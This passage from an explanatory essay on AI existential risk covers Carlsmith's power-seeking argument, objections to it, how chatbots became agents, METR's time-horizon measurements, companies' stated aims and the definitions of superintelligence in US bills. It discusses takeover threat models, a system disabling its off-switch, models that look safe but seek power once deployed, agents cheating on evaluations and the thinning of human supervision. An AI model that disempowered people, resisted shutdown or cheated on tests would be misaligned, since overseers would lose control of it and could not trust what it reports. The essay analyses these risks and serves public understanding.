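Someone who is certain that people will build strategically aware planners would therefore only about double Carlsmith's figure. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about what those planners' objectives are and whether people can correct them. If no such systems ever existed, Carlsmith's figure would be zero, but the total risk could still be above zero, because he left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people or a misaligned system causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

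The table is also a simplification, because the estimates depend on one another. For example, if only a few reckless developers had an incentive to build planners, their systems might be more dangerous than average, in which case the later estimates should be higher.

Carlsmith treated his numbers as rough and unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He said he would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all six premises. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it, and that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Doubling only his probability for Alignment Difficulty would have that effect, but his note doesn't give new figures for each premise.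 He now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

### Grace's objection

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned whether the reasons to expect goal-directed systems are reasons to expect dangerous ones. She listed three reasons: goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it without anyone intending to, and coherence may strengthen any goal-directedness a system already has. She objected that "goal-directed" is vague. These pressures may favour systems that are only weakly goal-directed, while the argument for catastrophe depends on systems that pursue a goal relentlessly.

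A travel assistant, for example, is more useful if it keeps looking for a flight after the first one sells out. This requires comparing flights and responding to obstacles, but not ranking every possible state of the world or considering plans for gaining control of the airline. The assistant is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, but it might never run anything like the off-switch calculation, because disabling the switch isn't among the plans it considers.

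In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point. They argued that her counterarguments either had answers in existing work or did not apply to a slightly different version of the argument for existential risk. They also thought current alignment methods would probably not prevent a catastrophe.

Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't need relentless maximisers. His planners needn't have simple, constant or long-term objectives, or plan in every situation. But weak goal-directedness would still be a reason to lower his estimates for Power-Seeking and Disempowerment, because a system that considers few plans is less likely to find one for gaining power. Systems might not stay weakly goal-directed, however. Customers would pay more for a travel assistant that tries harder, and developers can measure how often it succeeds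 more easily than how far it would go to succeed. Researchers later began to measure how strongly present-day language models pursue goals.

### How strong a goal catastrophe requires

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the main argument for how misaligned goals could lead to extinction, largely following Bostrom. They distinguished this route from accidents and misuse, in which people may supply the goal. They also found hardly any scholarly work that argued systematically against such fears, although the popular press had covered the criticism extensively.

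Thorstad separates three claims about power-seeking that others often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

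An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in a weak sense, but Thorstad argues that catastrophe requires something much worse. The agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed the harm. He accepts that training can produce faulty goals. In one experiment, a system rewarded for opening chests also learned to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment the argument needs.

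Thorstad expects systems trained on a large share of human knowledge to do better. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

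This is good evidence that the model understands why the plan would be wrong, but weak evidence about what it would do as an agent. As Russell replied to Brooks, a machine can understand an objection without having any reason to act on it. A model that had learned only to give acceptable answers would have replied the same way. Carlsmith's estimate for Alignment Difficulty also allows for this, since it includes systems that look attractive to deploy but would seek power once deployed.

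Thorstad's distinction still weakens any argument that moves directly from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". The agent in the off-switch calculation won't disable its switch if its goal deducts 50 units for doing so, however useful staying on would be. Thorstad in effect expects training to produce similarly large deductions for harming people. Carlsmith gives Alignment Difficulty a probability of 0.40, which leaves a 60 per cent chance that safe planners won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones, so he and Thorstad differ mainly about how far to trust training.

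## 2018 to 2026: how chatbots became agents and developers named autonomy as a goal

How far training can be trusted depends partly on what it rewards, and developers changed the rewards more than once between 2018 and 2026. They first rewarded language models for predicting text, then for giving answers that people liked, and later for finishing tasks. They also connected the models to tools and let them work for hours without approval. Over the same years, several leading companies said they hoped to build systems that could act independently.

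### From predicting text to finishing tasks

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting it to reduce a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty for "Paris" is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1. OpenAI built its first GPT model largely this way in 2018, and followed it with the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3.

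The penalty doesn't depend on a prediction's effects. The text being predicted already exists, so the model can't lower its penalty by making the world more predictable. Being helpful doesn't lower the penalty either. A model given a question may continue with five more, because people often write questions in lists.

OpenAI researchers dealt with this in early 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on good answers that people had written. People then compared the model's own answers, and the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. If the reward model scores two answers r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

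P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

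Human ratings reward an answer for the impression it makes. From 2024, developers increasingly rewarded models for results that a computer can check. Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a faulty program, and two attempts pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. One common method makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (1 minus the average), and the steps in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to repair the program. If the successful attempts involved reading an error message and trying something else, the model will do that more often. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this kind of training as a reason why progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and warns that progress in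 other work may not have sped up as much.

After this training, the model still only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands. The model writes a command to open a file or search the web, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, many scaffolds let it save notes and read them later. The bookkeeper's second system, which moved money out of savings, ran in a loop like this.

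Because the model is software, a user can also start many copies, give each part of the job, and have one copy direct the others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

The loop is simple and not especially new. In spring 2023 a free program called Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in one, and users found that it often got stuck repeating the same steps. Much of the later improvement came from better models, including some that developers had trained to work in loops.

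### Where a goal might come from

Bengio and colleagues think a model typically acquires goals when developers train it on instructions and human ratings. An answer can earn a good rating by being useful or merely by seeming useful, and the reward model can't always distinguish the two. The training therefore resembles the way Drexler's adviser ranks its plans, by whether the user will accept them.

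Rewarding models for finishing tasks has a stronger effect in the same direction. The reward arrives only at the end, after perhaps hundreds of steps, so it favours models that keep working towards a result and try another way when the first one fails. But if Turner is right about training, they might learn a habit of rereading error messages rather than a desire to pass tests.

Even a model with no lasting goal can work in a loop by continuing what a person with the user's goal would do. Some researchers think this is all a pure predictor ever does. *Simulators* (2022), by a writer who uses the name janus, argues that a language model can write characters who have goals without having any itself. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a fox and the rabbit it is chasing but have neither animal's goal. Similarly, a model can continue a story about a ruthless salesman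 with text that serves his aims, then write the suspicious customer's replies equally well.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot was only producing what a player might plausibly say, and hadn't settled on an object at the start as a person would. A chatbot that pleads not to be switched off may likewise be playing a machine from science fiction.

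The simulator view describes the first stage of training well, but it is less reassuring about agents. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that someone tricked into sending money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part. Later training also repeatedly rewards one character's successes, until that character appears almost regardless of what the user types. We could then attribute the goal to either the model or the character and still make the same predictions about what the system will do next. The distinction matters more for correcting the system, because a new prompt might replace a character but is unlikely to remove a tendency that training has built in.

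### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. Small errors add up over many steps, so an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish 90 per cent of the time.

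METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. METR staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct the scores.

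A 50 per cent threshold makes the agents look more capable than a stricter one would. If the odds of success halved each time a task doubled in length, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would have even odds on an 8-hour task and odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on a 2-hour task. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

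The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
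| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her prediction was much too low.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In May 2026 it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November it published a harder set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.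 At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the 7-month doubling time METR estimated for 2019 to 2025.

The trend is more certain than any single figure. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

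A tenfold increase is harder at some points on this scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early climb from GPT-4 may have been easier than it looks on the chart.

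A "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. METR says that when agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person would. An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job, because the tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have answers that a computer can mark. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

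### Agents on less tidy work

Work without a clear right answer is harder for agents. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

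The research group Epoch AI gave agents some of its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's figures for its own research are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

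Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such figures discredit forecasts that extend METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used an index of general capability to estimate that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he used the same models for both figures, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

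Statistics alone can't explain a gap that large, but it may reflect the work as much as the agents. An agent that completes almost half of the tasks lasting several hours, yet reaches 80 per cent only on 12-minute tasks, is probably often failing for reasons other than length. Some instructions will have been unclear, and some research ideas don't work whoever tries them. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80 per cent horizon.

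The two kinds of measurement have different implications for arguments about catastrophe. Agents can already pursue a well-defined goal through days' worth of skilled work, so goal-directed autonomy is no longer hypothetical. They are much less reliable at deciding what is worth doing, which a system would need to do to run a company or a long campaign against human opposition.

### What developers said they were building

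OpenAI made autonomy part of its definition of AGI in April 2018, before it had a useful chatbot. Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Good and Bostrom had compared a machine's intellect with a person's, whereas OpenAI compared how well they do jobs, most of which require a system to act. The charter doesn't mention bodies or robots, but much valuable work is physical, so the definition may require machines that can do some of it, depending on how one reads "most".

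In 2023 OpenAI began to write about superintelligence. *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed using AI to help people evaluate and monitor more complex models, and later to help find better alignment techniques. In May, *Governance of superintelligence* predicted that within ten years AI systems could outperform experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That July the company announced a "superalignment" team and acknowledged that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher to help control superintelligence.

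Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. Besides answering questions, it could carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks autonomously, asking for clarification where necessary, as a good employee would. It would have no body but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, working separately or together. This is the fullest description any of the companies has given, and it includes intelligence, the means to act and autonomy, with goals that come from whoever assigns the tasks.

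Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected this emphasis on automated work in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025). He wrote that other companies wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would give everyone a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them achieve their own goals. He expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He didn't explain how much it would do without asking the user.

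In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely set aside the question of when AGI would arrive. He called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead set a target of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* also reports a target of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described the 2028 system as one that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. He also thought superintelligence might be less than ten years away.

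Microsoft took the opposite approach a week later, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Roth quotes him as ruling out an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy". Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes the planned system as subordinate and controllable. In an interview summarised in Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, he gave three conditions: the system could not have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals.

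Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, lists "advanced autonomy" among the dangerous capabilities the company checks its models for. Microsoft defines this as the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development. By then, OpenAI had set a date for achieving nearly the same capability.

Microsoft then drafted more specific rules for its own models. The draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 report in *THE Journal*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

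OpenAI has recently said more about people's role than it did in its charter. In April 2026 it published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets as a shift from future AGI towards questions of power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and prefers to give general AI to as many people as possible. In September, OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says the automated researcher will work under human supervision, and that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Its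 second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published in November, treats its agents' uneven performance as evidence about how close self-improvement is.

Google DeepMind has been less specific. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025), it described AGI as at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and wrote that combining AGI with agentic abilities could let AI plan and carry out actions autonomously. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, the campaigners Soares and Yudkowsky quote an interviewer who asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. He answered, "No, not an uncontrolled one".

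| Company and date | Term | Is independent action part of the aim? | Is physical action named? | Limits promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Yes, in research | No | Human supervision; people set priorities and decide on deployment |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and November 2026 | Powerful AI | Yes, for tasks lasting up to weeks | Yes, through robots and laboratory equipment | A delay of at least six weeks in training the next model; a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research |
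| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | AGI | Described as a possibility | No, though it has a separate robotics programme | No uncontrolled intelligence explosion, according to Hassabis |
| Meta, July 2025 | Personal superintelligence | Unclear; it helps users pursue their own goals | No, only devices that see and hear | Care over risks and over which models to release openly |
| Microsoft, November 2025 and September 2026 | Humanist superintelligence | Only within limits | No | No total autonomy, self-improvement or self-chosen goals; the draft code requires models to accept shutdown |

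Anthropic's limits come from Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They slow the company down but do not change its description of powerful AI.

### What declared aims prove

Soares and Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe what the companies say about their goals. They write that these companies are setting out to make superintelligences, and that chatbots are only "a pit stop along the way". They add that Microsoft, Amazon and Google planned to spend $75 billion to $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and that Meta offered as much as $200 million to hire a single researcher.

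Spending on this scale is better evidence than a mission statement, because companies are unlikely to spend so much just to keep up appearances. It doesn't show how independent they want their systems to be, since the same data centre could run Drexler's translation service or an autonomous superintelligence. Most of the statements that Soares and Yudkowsky quote are also about intelligence rather than independence. They quote Amodei's remark about Nobel Prize winners but omit what he says about working alone for weeks, which would have supported their argument better.

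Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar claim but describes the aim more narrowly. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says the leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a person can do. It then argues separately that a superintelligence would very probably be goal-oriented. This second argument doesn't rely on the companies' announcements, and if it is right, it hardly matters whether they want autonomy.

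Others see these statements as marketing. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, accuse AI companies of hype, and argue that phrases such as "runaway model" let companies blame their products for their own failures. Companies do have a motive to exaggerate, because an ambitious aim can attract investors whether or not anybody knows how to achieve it. OpenAI announced its dated targets just as it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, and Altman said at the time that the company might completely fail to meet them.

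But the companies also use these agents themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Hype might explain the dates, but not why a company would spend so much on agents for its own staff.

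OpenAI's current system looks more like delegated labour than an independent scientist. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a layer of workers around human researchers, who decide what needs doing and assign bounded tasks. This is close to what Drexler expected. The 2028 system would have much more freedom because, as Fortune reports, it could set its own research questions. A person might still choose the field and the budget, as the head of a laboratory does.

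"Autonomous" can therefore mean finishing an assignment without help or choosing the assignment. The companies mostly want the first, and Microsoft explicitly rules out goals that a system sets for itself. That limits these systems, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a machine choosing its own goal. Russell's coffee robot got its goal from a person, and a system under human direction still has to work out the steps itself. Microsoft's rule that a model must fail rather than work around its restrictions addresses the argument more directly. It serves the same purpose as the 50-unit deduction for disabling the off switch, provided that training makes the model follow it.

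Supervision also becomes harder as delegated work grows. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a tenth of the time the agent spent. At 3.1 agent-workdays for each eight-hour human day, a researcher would spend about two and a half hours a day checking. With ten times as much agent work, checking would take almost 25 hours a day, so the researcher would have to sample the work or have other agents review it. OpenAI could formally keep its promise of human supervision while people examined a smaller and smaller share of what the agents did.

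There is as much reason to doubt the limits developers promise as the ambitions they declare, because neither is binding unless someone outside the company can enforce it. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and Altman says the company expects to revise its principles as it learns more.

These developments bear mainly on the Incentives premise of Carlsmith's argument. Companies that pay for agents and plan for more capable ones evidently think that an AI's ability to plan is useful, so his 20 per cent chance that the premise is false now looks too high. But removing that doubt would raise his overall estimate only a little. His estimates for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking matter more, and companies' plans don't settle those.

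## 2023 to 2026: where researchers and lawmakers set the threshold for superintelligence

Most companies that aim to build superintelligence haven't specified how they would know if they had succeeded. A legal ban would need a clearer definition, because courts would have to decide which systems it covers. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have proposed more exact definitions, nearly all based only on a system's abilities. The exception is in a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, which defines superintelligence as also being able to operate autonomously for long periods. Even so, the bill's wording may cover systems that only answer questions.

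### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which grades AI on performance and generality. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises performance as how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks at which a system reaches a given standard. From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with skilled adults, so a translation program at the 90th percentile has to outperform 90 per cent of people who can translate, which is much harder than outperforming 90 per cent of the population.

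| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
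| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Autonomy is not part of either scale. Morris and colleagues grade it in a separate table, in which people use an AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert, or let it act as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A Level 5 general system that people used only as a consultant would therefore still count as a superintelligence.

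Even with exact percentiles, a general system's level depends on which tasks we test and how many it has to pass. Suppose a system outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults at 60 tasks out of 100, but only 20 per cent of them at the other 40. It is a Virtuoso if it has to reach a level on more than half of the tasks, but not even Competent if it has to do so on nine-tenths of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to give the choice of tasks a firmer basis by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

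The division into narrow and general is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five grades instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category between narrow and general for systems that can attempt almost anything but excel only in some fields. This category describes the leading models of 2026 better than either "narrow" or "general" does.

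### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold much higher. They define ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. For AGI they use Morris's Level 2, roughly the median person on most cognitive tasks. Most of them also work at Google DeepMind, and they include Legg and Hutter, whose universal measure puts all agents on one scale but has no threshold for superintelligence.

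They illustrate this with an imaginary contest against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than the experts in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to beat 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

Good and Bostrom compared a machine with the best individuals. Genewein and colleagues compare it with groups, partly because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies, and they didn't want their definition to depend on whether those copies are one mind or many. They use the best result that any number of people could achieve, so the standard isn't lower for a problem that one genius would solve faster than a committee.

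Limiting people to 2010 technology keeps the comparison fixed. If they could use any technology, the threshold would rise as their technology improved. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, but ten years with 2010 technology is not enough to build one.

They considered a different definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to what it can do. This definition would probably be harder to satisfy, because people might keep contributing something for a long time. They also thought it invited a misunderstanding. Even if people had no cognitive work left to add, somebody would still have to use the system for things that people find worthwhile.

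Nobody can stage the contest. Mathematics has a rough substitute, because a machine may solve a problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades. Diplomacy and running a company, which the definition also covers, have no similar record.

Genewein and colleagues stress that winning the contest wouldn't make a system all-powerful, because physics and the difficulty of some calculations would still limit it. It might be unable to cure ageing, for example. A system could therefore meet their definition without having the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom's argument for catastrophe requires. Their definition also doesn't mention goals or human approval, although it is hard to imagine a system outperforming a research field without deciding for itself what to try next.

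### The book and the 2025 Statement

Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. The definition excludes problems where people leave little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play without ever losing.

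Steering here means an ability. A navigation program, for example, can find a route to wherever the driver wants to go, but has no destination of its own. The definition therefore comes closer than Good's to describing an agent, but it doesn't require the machine to have goals of its own. The book argues separately that superintelligence would cause human extinction.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bengio and Russell signed. It concerns systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They don't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how much public support would be enough.

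The statement also welcomes "innovative AI tools" that may improve health and prosperity, apparently treating them as distinct from superintelligence. But because it defines superintelligence only by performance, a sufficiently capable version of Karnofsky's tool AI would be both, and the prohibition would cover it.

### Two bills in Congress

The two US bills disagree about whether autonomy is part of superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first in September 2025 as S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of the following characteristics:

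- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can enable a device or software to potentially modify or enhance itself independently, in ways that could plausibly get around human control and that pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

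The first condition covers autonomy and, by referring to "broad objectives", something close to goal-directedness, though a person can supply the objectives. The bill covers unintended goals in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario. That definition is much looser and includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, so a fairly ordinary malfunction could count.

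S. 2938 would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part before deploying their systems, and those that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge how close AI is to superintelligence and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is an enthusiastic analysis that identifies only small problems with the bill.

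Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the second bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as a system that meets either of two tests. The first is the ability to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is the ability to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

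The text of the bill seems to set a higher standard than this summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that equalled people at 40 per cent of tasks and did badly at the rest might satisfy the summary, since 40 per cent could be a broad range. It would fail the test Stan describes, because it would only equal people, and at fewer than half of tasks.

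Both sponsors present the bill as a response to machines that escape human control. In Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, Sanders asks whether we want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". But under the first test, the bill would ban any sufficiently capable system, even one that people controlled completely.

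The second test doesn't require broad capability, so it could cover the planners in Carlsmith's argument, which outperform people only at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion. It would also cover an obedient system that would overthrow a government only if its owner asked, because the test concerns what a system can do.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Sanders-Casar |
|---|---|---|
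| Broad human-level or greater capability | Required | Enough by itself |
| Long autonomous operation | Required | Not required |
| Possible self-modification | Required | Not required |
| Ability to disempower humanity | Not required | Enough by itself |
| Training computation that makes a system "advanced AI" | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations or more |
| Main effect | Compulsory testing of advanced AI | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new department sets rules |
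| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 | Introduced on 23 September 2026, without a bill number that day |

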